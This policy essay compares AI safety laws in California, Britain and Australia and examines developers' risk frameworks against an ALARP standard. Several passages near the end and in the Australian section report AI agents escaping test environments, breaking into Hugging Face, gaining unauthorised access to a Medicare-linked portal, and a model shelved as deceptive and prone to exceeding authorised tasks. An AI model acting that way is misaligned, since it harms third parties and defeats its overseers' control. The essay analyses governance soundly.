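A company that must follow its own framework has to reduce risk only as far as the framework promises. Suppose Company A promises to keep the yearly chance that someone steals its most dangerous model below 1 in 1,000, but manages only 1 in 500. Company B promises 1 in 50 and achieves it. If the models are equally dangerous, Company B creates ten times the risk, yet only Company A has broken its promise, which gives both companies a legal reason to promise less.

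In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by penalising companies that break their own frameworks. But it lacks SB 1047's link between the quality of a company's framework and its liability, which Anthropic had counted among that bill's main benefits.

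In principle, the Attorney General could enforce an ALARP duty under SB 53. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would add safeguards until the cost became grossly disproportionate, the Attorney General could seek a penalty when it failed to do so. Developers have little reason to make this commitment, because SB 53 doesn't impose the duty on those that leave it out.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* takes a more generous view, arguing that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", while conceding that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. The definition establishes which harms companies' frameworks must address, but not how far companies must reduce them. A court applying SB 53 can assess whether a company kept its commitments, but the statute provides no standard for deciding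 whether those commitments were sufficient.

Ordinary negligence law still applies, so a framework could matter more than SB 53 itself suggests. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. A published framework shows which dangers a company foresaw and which safeguards it thought necessary. Someone harmed by the company's model could use the framework as evidence against it, or compare the framework with a competitor's stricter one.

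Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer owed them care and that its carelessness caused their injury, which may be difficult if a criminal used the model. SB 1047 would have made it clearer that developers can share responsibility for such misuse. Negligence law also mostly responds to injuries that have already happened, whereas ALARP applies to a hazardous plant even when there has been no accident.

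### The laws at the end of 2026

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, becoming the third state with such a law, and modelled it on those of California and New York, according to KPMG (2026). KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice, though the federal government may try to override state AI laws. Morrison Foerster reports that all three let developers meet some of the state requirements by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

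Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that governments that act too early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies some means of checking them, which is meant to produce the evidence that later rules will need.

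This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute in 2025. It is weaker against a general duty, because reasonable care and ALARP do not specify any particular safeguard, and what they require changes as knowledge improves. The better objection to a general duty is that courts and regulators would have to apply it without knowing much about the risks, though incident reports and published tests might gradually help.

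Singer and colleagues also say California should go beyond SB 53. They want the state to build up outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. California has yet to settle how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. Two of the report's writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these questions, one to Anthropic and the other to the Office of Emergency Services.

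A lawsuit has shown that the new law has little to do with whether safeguards are adequate. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

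Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it misled the public in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. States have also used public nuisance claims against makers of firearms and opioids. Neither of Bonta's claims rests on a duty of care in SB 53, which has none. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who calls both arguments novel and untested.

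OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because *The T.J. Hooper* held that a whole industry can be careless. The defence may be stronger here, since neither of Bonta's claims is an ordinary negligence claim.

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves and a state power to shut AI down in an emergency. The bill he vetoed in 2024 included outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Legislators could write the baseline standards as a duty to reduce risk, or only as a list of what every framework must contain.

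## British and Australian proposals for a general safety duty

Britain and Australia could extend the duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) to frontier AI more easily than other countries, because their employers, inspectors and courts already apply it to workplaces. However, their proposals for frontier developers hardly use this wording. In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a duty on developers to prevent harm, and the Australian government announced six duties that were more specific.

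### The same phrase in two workplace laws

The British Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not define "reasonably practicable", so the test comes from *Edwards*. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, defines the term in section 18. A business weighs how likely a hazard is, how much harm it could do, what the business knows or ought reasonably to know about it, and what suitable ways there are to remove or reduce the risk. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

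The two countries also place the burden of proof differently. Section 40 of the British Act makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In Australia, the prosecution must prove that the employer failed to take a reasonably practicable measure. A British AI law that borrowed the phrase "reasonably practicable" without an equivalent of section 40 would lose much of the duty's strictness.

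### AI at work and the duty to the public

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) holds that the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable already covers AI in the workplace. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goals without prescribing methods, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and meet this duty, including by dealing with cyber threats. HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery. It hopes that AI risk will eventually stop being novel and that employers will manage it like any other.

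Suppose a warehouse company uses a language model to direct its forklift trucks, and the model sends one into a walkway. The Health and Safety Executive can ask the company why it did not fit a sensor or fence off the route. But the developer chose the model's training data and safeguards long before the company bought the model. The warehouse's risk assessment would also do nothing to stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a water company.

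The 1974 Act also protects some people outside the workplace. Section 3 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their businesses do not expose people they do not employ to health or safety risks. It protects the neighbours of a chemical plant, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers people endangered by an AI laboratory in London.

That would stretch the section a long way. The section would not cover a cyberattack that cost billions of pounds but injured nobody. The Act applies mainly to activities in Great Britain, whereas most frontier developers are based abroad. A prosecutor would also have to show that a stranger's misuse of a model was a risk created by the way the developer ran its business. HSE's list of its responsibilities includes one broad item, AI that affects its "role to protect people and places", but HSE has announced no plan to supervise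 frontier developers.

This gap follows from a deliberate policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how British governments came to rely on existing regulators to govern AI where people use it, and avoided regulating the technology itself. The policy works if the user controls the risk. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. HSE also holds that those who create a risk are best placed to control it, but under its current remit it can usually hold only the employer using the AI to account.

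### Principles first, rules later

A broad duty is one of two basic ways to regulate developers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule, such as an order to test models for dangerous capabilities by a named protocol. Companies know what a rule requires and regulators can enforce it cheaply, but it goes out of date and encourages companies to follow its wording rather than its purpose. A principle still applies when circumstances change, but companies are less sure what it requires and it costs more to enforce.

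Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommend that governments start mainly with principles, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies comply, and governments would urgently strengthen their regulators' abilities. The requirements would become more specific over time. The team applied this approach to the nine practices in the British government's 2023 guidance, asking for each how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it.

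British workplace safety developed in a similar way. Parliament set a general duty, and HSE made it more specific by recognising good practice. SFAIRP is also a principle, but it gives a regulator more guidance than "safe and secure" does, because it indicates when a company has done enough to reduce risk.

The case for starting with principles rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
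- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The assumption about changing risks has held up well. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament in September, that since late 2024 it had taken five months for the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably handle to double, and that the newest models had done much better than this trend predicted. At that pace, this length grows about fivefold in a year, so a rule based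 on a fixed task length would soon need rewriting.

The two assumptions about regulators are harder to combine, because a regulator with little expertise may be as bad at judging a company's practices as at writing rules. SFAIRP makes this worse by requiring a judgement about cost. Suppose a developer says that a new monitoring system would cost £50 million a year and stop only one attack in a hundred. The developer has the engineers, usage records and accounts behind these figures, and an inspector who cannot test them has little choice but to accept them. A principle of this kind therefore depends on the expert oversight that Schuett and colleagues also recommend.

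In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain to oversee the development of the most advanced AI, a stage that British policy had not covered. They also proposed separate defences against AI tools for biological design. They acknowledge that Britain has less influence than its competitors because it lacks America's hold over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A developer that found a British regulator too demanding could withhold its model from Britain and lose only a small part of its worldwide sales.

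### The missing British bill

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the British government argued for binding requirements. It reasoned that regulators responsible for particular sectors might be unable to control a highly capable general-purpose model that poses risks across all sectors. But it said it would legislate only if voluntary measures and existing legal powers proved inadequate and it could find a targeted remedy.

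Labour won the general election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues reported that it had not yet acted on this promise. In October 2026, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

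The history of online safety law suggests what could happen to a general duty if ministers draft one. In 2019 Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, published a proposal by Lorna Woods and William Perrin for a statutory duty of care on social media companies. Drawing on the 1974 Act, they argued that companies should look for hazards in their own services and reduce them, and that a regulator should check the results. The argument applies at least as well to frontier developers, who know far more about their models than officials do.

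The government took up the idea, but by the time Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, the single duty had become a long list of separate ones. Many of them require "proportionate" measures, and what counts as proportionate depends partly on the provider's size and capacity. HSE, by contrast, does not let a company omit a safeguard because it cannot afford it. If an AI bill followed the Act's approach, a small laboratory with a dangerous model could argue for weaker safeguards than a large competitor with an equally dangerous one.

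Online harms are also easier to supervise in one respect, because they happen every day and a regulator can see whether they become less common after a platform changes its design. A regulator enforcing a duty to prevent rare AI catastrophes would have to rely on tests and estimates.

### The Commons committee and the duty to prevent harm

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a much larger set of laws. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it observes that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identifies ten gaps. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee thinks the government should decide this and be accountable to Parliament.

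British safety regulators already have powers or procedures that would fill several of the gaps:

| Gap identified by the committee | Equivalent in British workplace or industrial safety |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | HSE's tolerability bands |
| Legal power to examine models | Inspectors can enter workplaces and demand documents |
| Safety evidence before release | Operators of the most hazardous plants submit safety cases |
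| Mandatory incident reporting | Employers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous occurrences |
| Power to stop deployment | Inspectors can prohibit a dangerous activity immediately |

Other gaps concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, models that cannot be recalled once released, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Security Institute fills some of these gaps through voluntary cooperation with developers. The committee praises its work but stresses that it is not a regulator. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the institute considers the model less safe than the company does.

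The committee suggests five approaches that may all be needed together. One is "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". The others are targeted legislation against known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

In its summary, the committee states the duty without a limit such as "so far as is reasonably practicable". Whether the duty had such a limit would largely determine what it meant. British law has had unqualified safety duties before. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), a worker injured his thumb on a grinding wheel, and his employer argued that a wheel fenced well enough to prevent the accident would be useless. The House of Lords held that the Factories Act required secure fencing anyway.

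A duty as strict as the one in *Frost* could work for a grinding wheel because the danger was specific and everyone knew where it was. A general-purpose model used by millions of people will eventually help someone write a convincing fraudulent email. If the developer's duty to prevent harm were as strict, that email could put it in breach, however good its safeguards. Courts would then have to enforce something close to a ban on capable models or read the duty more narrowly. It would be better for Parliament to set the limit itself, and SFAIRP is one that British courts and inspectors already know how to apply.

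Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future*, an earlier British proposal, raises the same difficulty. It calls for statutory duties requiring organisations to achieve the objective of "doing no harm", and asks the government to consult on and test the definition. The objective itself is absolute, though consultation could produce a workable limit.

Any limit based on cost also needs some agreement about the size of the risk. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. So the committee is right to treat defining acceptable risk as a task for the government, separate from the duty on developers.

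The government has not formally replied to the committee's report. It normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. But when senior MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, he called for "a new conversation about AI". According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote that its report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted.

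*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its central principle as humans always retaining control over AI systems. Because "always" makes no allowance for cost, the principle resembles HSE's intolerable band more than a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Burnham addressed it to other nations, and it does not yet bind any company.

### Australia's six duties

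Australia has changed course more often than Britain. In September 2024 its government consulted on compulsory rules for AI in high-risk settings. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* reports that the consultation paper contained ten proposed guardrails and three options for putting them into law: amending existing laws, passing a framework law to guide those amendments, or passing a single AI Act. The government also proposed treating advanced general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

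By December 2025 ministers had moved away from compulsory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources as part of the National AI Plan, describes relying on existing regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute that would test models and give advice. Seven months later the government changed its position again, moving from voluntary to mandatory standards, with a new Office of AI and legislation expected in early 2027, according to *Australian AI Update*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The standards also cover copyright and data centres, and ministers presented them partly as a way to secure investment on Australia's terms, according to the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*.

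In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the public did not learn of it until September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee responded by recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

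On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced six duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would have to assess risks and keep disclosing information about their safety and security frameworks.

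These accounts contain no requirement to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A duty to assess risk and disclose a framework resembles California's SB 53, although compulsory outside evaluation goes further than that law. An evaluator could report that a model was dangerous, but without a standard for acceptable risk, the regulator would have no clear basis for telling the company how much safer to make it. The security duty could provide part of that basis if the legislation says how strong the controls must be.

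Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI cyber breaches, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious failures to comply. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models and has not set a date to introduce the legislation. Two weeks after the announcement, the parliamentary committee published its final report with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

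Another Australian proposal, the planned Digital Duty of Care, comes closer to a general duty. The Attorney-General's Department says it would put "the onus on AI companies" to design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. The government first announced the duty in November 2024 for online platforms, and ministers spoke of reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. That standard is closer to the reasonable care of negligence law than to SFAIRP. Australian legislators could borrow a stricter test from section 18 of their workplace law, which is worded to apply regardless of the technology.

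### A national duty and a worldwide risk

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Most of the people those models could harm also live outside Britain. If Britain copied SFAIRP into an AI law, it would be unclear whether the regulator should count the risk to them. This problem seldom arises for a factory, whose possible victims mostly live nearby.

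Suppose a safeguard costs £200 million a year and prevents an expected £1 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Britain has a little under 1% of that population, so its share of the benefit is about £8 million. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, a regulator that counted only British victims could not require the developer to spend more than about £80 million, so the developer could refuse the safeguard. The limit would be lower in Australia, which has fewer than half as many people. If every country of Britain's size or smaller reasoned this way, none of them would require a safeguard whose worldwide benefit is five times its cost.

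Legislators could avoid this by stating that harm abroad counts. An upper limit on risk would also help, because a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe does not loosen when most of the victims are foreign. The British committee is seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which Britain could pursue during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Such a convention could settle harm to which people each country's regulator must count.

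### What developers have said

Developers in both countries have spoken mainly about incidents and testing, and did so before the November proposals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to the British committee on 13 October, five weeks before it published its recommendations. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that MPs questioned them about warnings from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who had left over safety concerns, and about how the companies work with the AI Security Institute.

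In Australia, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach and told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Mandatory reporting was one of the duties Albanese announced a month later. It is probably one of the cheapest to meet, because a company can report every breach on time without spending more to prevent the next one.

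Xinhua reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. If a SFAIRP duty had covered the incident, a regulator could have asked why this monitoring was not in place in June. OpenAI installed it within about four months of the breach, which suggests that neither cost nor technical difficulty had prevented this earlier. The company might still have replied that it could not have foreseen the danger. Under a definition like the one in section 18, the regulator would then ask what a frontier developer ought reasonably to have known by June about how its models behave with internet access.

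## How developers decide what risk to accept

No law in force sets a maximum level of risk for a frontier AI model, so each developer applies its own tests and describes them in a safety framework. Some developers specify safeguards for each level of capability. Others take the risk that remains after safeguards and compare it with a limit, weigh it against the model's benefits, or ask how much the model adds to existing danger. Most combine several of these tests. None of the tests requires a developer to keep reducing risk until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable, as an ALARP duty would.

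### Six companies' tests

The table compares six developers, using Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the other companies' frameworks from 2025.

| Company | Kind of test | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability threshold, then residual risk | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind | Capability threshold, then a general weighing | Balances "safety with innovation" |
| Meta | Marginal risk, then residual risk | Would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario; "moderate levels" of risk |
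| Microsoft | Capability levels, with a re-test after safeguards | Gives each model a "risk classification" |
| xAI | Severity of harm and whether it is justified | Risks "material and unjustifiable" |
| Anthropic | Risks weighed against benefits | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same condition during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Minimising a risk would ordinarily mean reducing it as far as possible, which is stricter than ALARP, but "sufficiently" removes most of that strictness. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars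 of damage. As Stelling and colleagues point out in their study of 12 frameworks, OpenAI does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. A chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in a million could both count as sufficiently minimised.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model poses a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework describes a "holistic" assessment of risk but gives no method for balancing safety against innovation. The company declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, because it considers the capability levels for that risk exploratory.

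Meta describes specific catastrophes, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of them and Meta's safeguards fail. This is a test of marginal risk, because a model that only matches a dangerous tool already in circulation would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. For other models, Meta aims for "moderate" risk, which it does not define.

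Microsoft ties its security measures to a model's capability level and tests the model again once safeguards are in place. It also lists measures against misuse, such as monitoring what a model produces, but does not specify which measures apply at which level.

xAI names the harm it wants to prevent, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are material and unjustifiable, without explaining what would justify them. An earlier draft of its framework had specific capability thresholds. xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

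### From a limit on risk to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic has changed its test the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a limit on residual risk, although Anthropic never put a number on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

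Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it.

A model can pass a test of whether its benefits outweigh its risks even if its developer leaves out a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year and causes an expected $100 million of harm, and a $1 million filter would halve the harm. The benefits far exceed the harm with or without the filter, so the model passes either way. Under ALARP, the developer would compare the filter's cost with the $50 million of harm it prevents, and would have to add the filter even without a disproportion factor.

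Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ more for more dangerous capabilities. For models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry. For models that could replace world-leading specialists in designing new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter, and would probably require security at about the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in safety practices but does not guarantee how safe its models will be.

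### Promises to go beyond the test

Anthropic has arrangements that could reduce risk further after a model has passed. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports whether it has met them, though it calls them public goals, not hard commitments. When outsiders review a risk report, they must recommend ways to reduce the risk further, but Anthropic's policy does not require it to adopt them.

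The third arrangement comes closest to ALARP because it takes cost into account. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could make the same improvement at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it. In one respect this goes further than HSE's practice, since HSE would evaluate a leading company's safeguard before enforcing it on others. But Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up. The clause also does not cover a cheap and effective safeguard that no competitor has adopted.

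OpenAI's requirement to minimise risk "sufficiently" has no comparable clause about what happens afterwards. Once the company judges that a model meets the requirement, its incentive to reduce risk further comes from customers, publicity and the prospect of liability.

### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built a model with similar dangerous abilities and weaker protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision but, according to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 allows comparisons with competitors to justify a release.

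Under the framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a high-risk system without one. Before doing so, it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic, which gives the fullest reasons, argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

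Every developer can regard itself as the careful one. If five companies all follow this reasoning, none of them pauses, even if all five would prefer everyone to pause. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. So its reason for making its own promises conditional is also a reason for a legal duty that binds its competitors.

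Anthropic has retained two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully replace its research staff at competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
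| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall safety, as far as it can tell |

The most likely situation may be a third one. If three rivals are close behind and one of them has weak or unknown safeguards, Anthropic has no significant lead and cannot show that every competitor is careful. It has promised to "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but the policy does not require it to.

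Suppose Anthropic needs six months to make such a model safe and expects a rival to have a similar one in two months. Its promise to delay would last at most until it no longer considered its lead significant. A fixed limit on risk would keep the model off the market for the full six months. An ALARP duty falls between the two. A rival's conduct can reduce a safeguard's benefit, as in the earlier example of a filter that sends attackers elsewhere, but the company would still have to justify each safeguard it left out.

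The current policy makes this reasoning easier to examine. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and defends its decision partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must describe their models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the risk report.

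### Why companies avoid a direct limit

The Frontier Model Forum found risk thresholds hard to implement. In 2025 it also objected that a fixed threshold could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards, an objection that Stelling and colleagues cite.

These difficulties call for different remedies. Better data and risk models would make a limit easier to apply, but a company that loses customers by obeying the limit would still need a rule that also binds its rivals. The competitive objection also applies to capability thresholds, which is why companies have attached clauses about competitors to them.

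### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of SaferAI, tested how much companies commit to in their published frameworks. They turned the risk-management procedure of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria and scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each. A firm promise earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The procedure's four components, from identifying risks to governing the process, carried equal weight.

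Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% | 20% |
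| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. In governance, the median company would rise from 20% to 75%, so good practices exist that most companies have not adopted. In risk analysis it would reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well. Under an ALARP duty, a developer could hardly argue that appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor was grossly disproportionate when another company had already done so. It could plausibly argue, however, that nobody can reliably estimate catastrophic risk.

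Companies scored low on the question closest to ALARP, which was how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes in words the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%. Almost no company had sought outside guidance on this or explained why its tolerance level differed from those in other industries.

The study also traced how companies changed their promises. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. xAI had promised to let outside experts test its safeguards, but later said only that it "may" do so for its publications. Neither company clearly explained its changes. Anthropic also weakened its promises in 2026 but published its reasons at length. Acceptance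 criteria give the public little protection if companies can rewrite them at will, although a published explanation at least lets people see what was weakened.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their safety, so a company scores badly if it leaves good practices unpublished and well if it makes generous promises and breaks them. xAI, for instance, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Scorers gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it too high to catch a dangerous model. They also had to judge whether a passage addressed a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), and that judgment can change a company's total even if its conduct is the same.

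SaferAI chose the benchmark, and also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, to write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so others can check it. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it considers more than published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which also looks at companies' wider conduct, ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, moved Meta from sixth to fourth and gave xAI a failing grade.

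A perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a company met an ALARP duty. The procedure behind the benchmark lets a developer accept risk right up to its tolerance, so a company earns credit for setting a clear limit but not for reducing risk further below it.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how a company applies its test than the test's wording alone. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). All of OpenAI's earlier models had been at the High level.

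The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent, and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet these controls. It did this before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold, which is consistent with the precautionary principle that HSE follows.

But the controls came late. In the previous three weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times, once breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and began to rewrite its framework, according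 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop alone. But they lasted days or weeks, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would wait six months.

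On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

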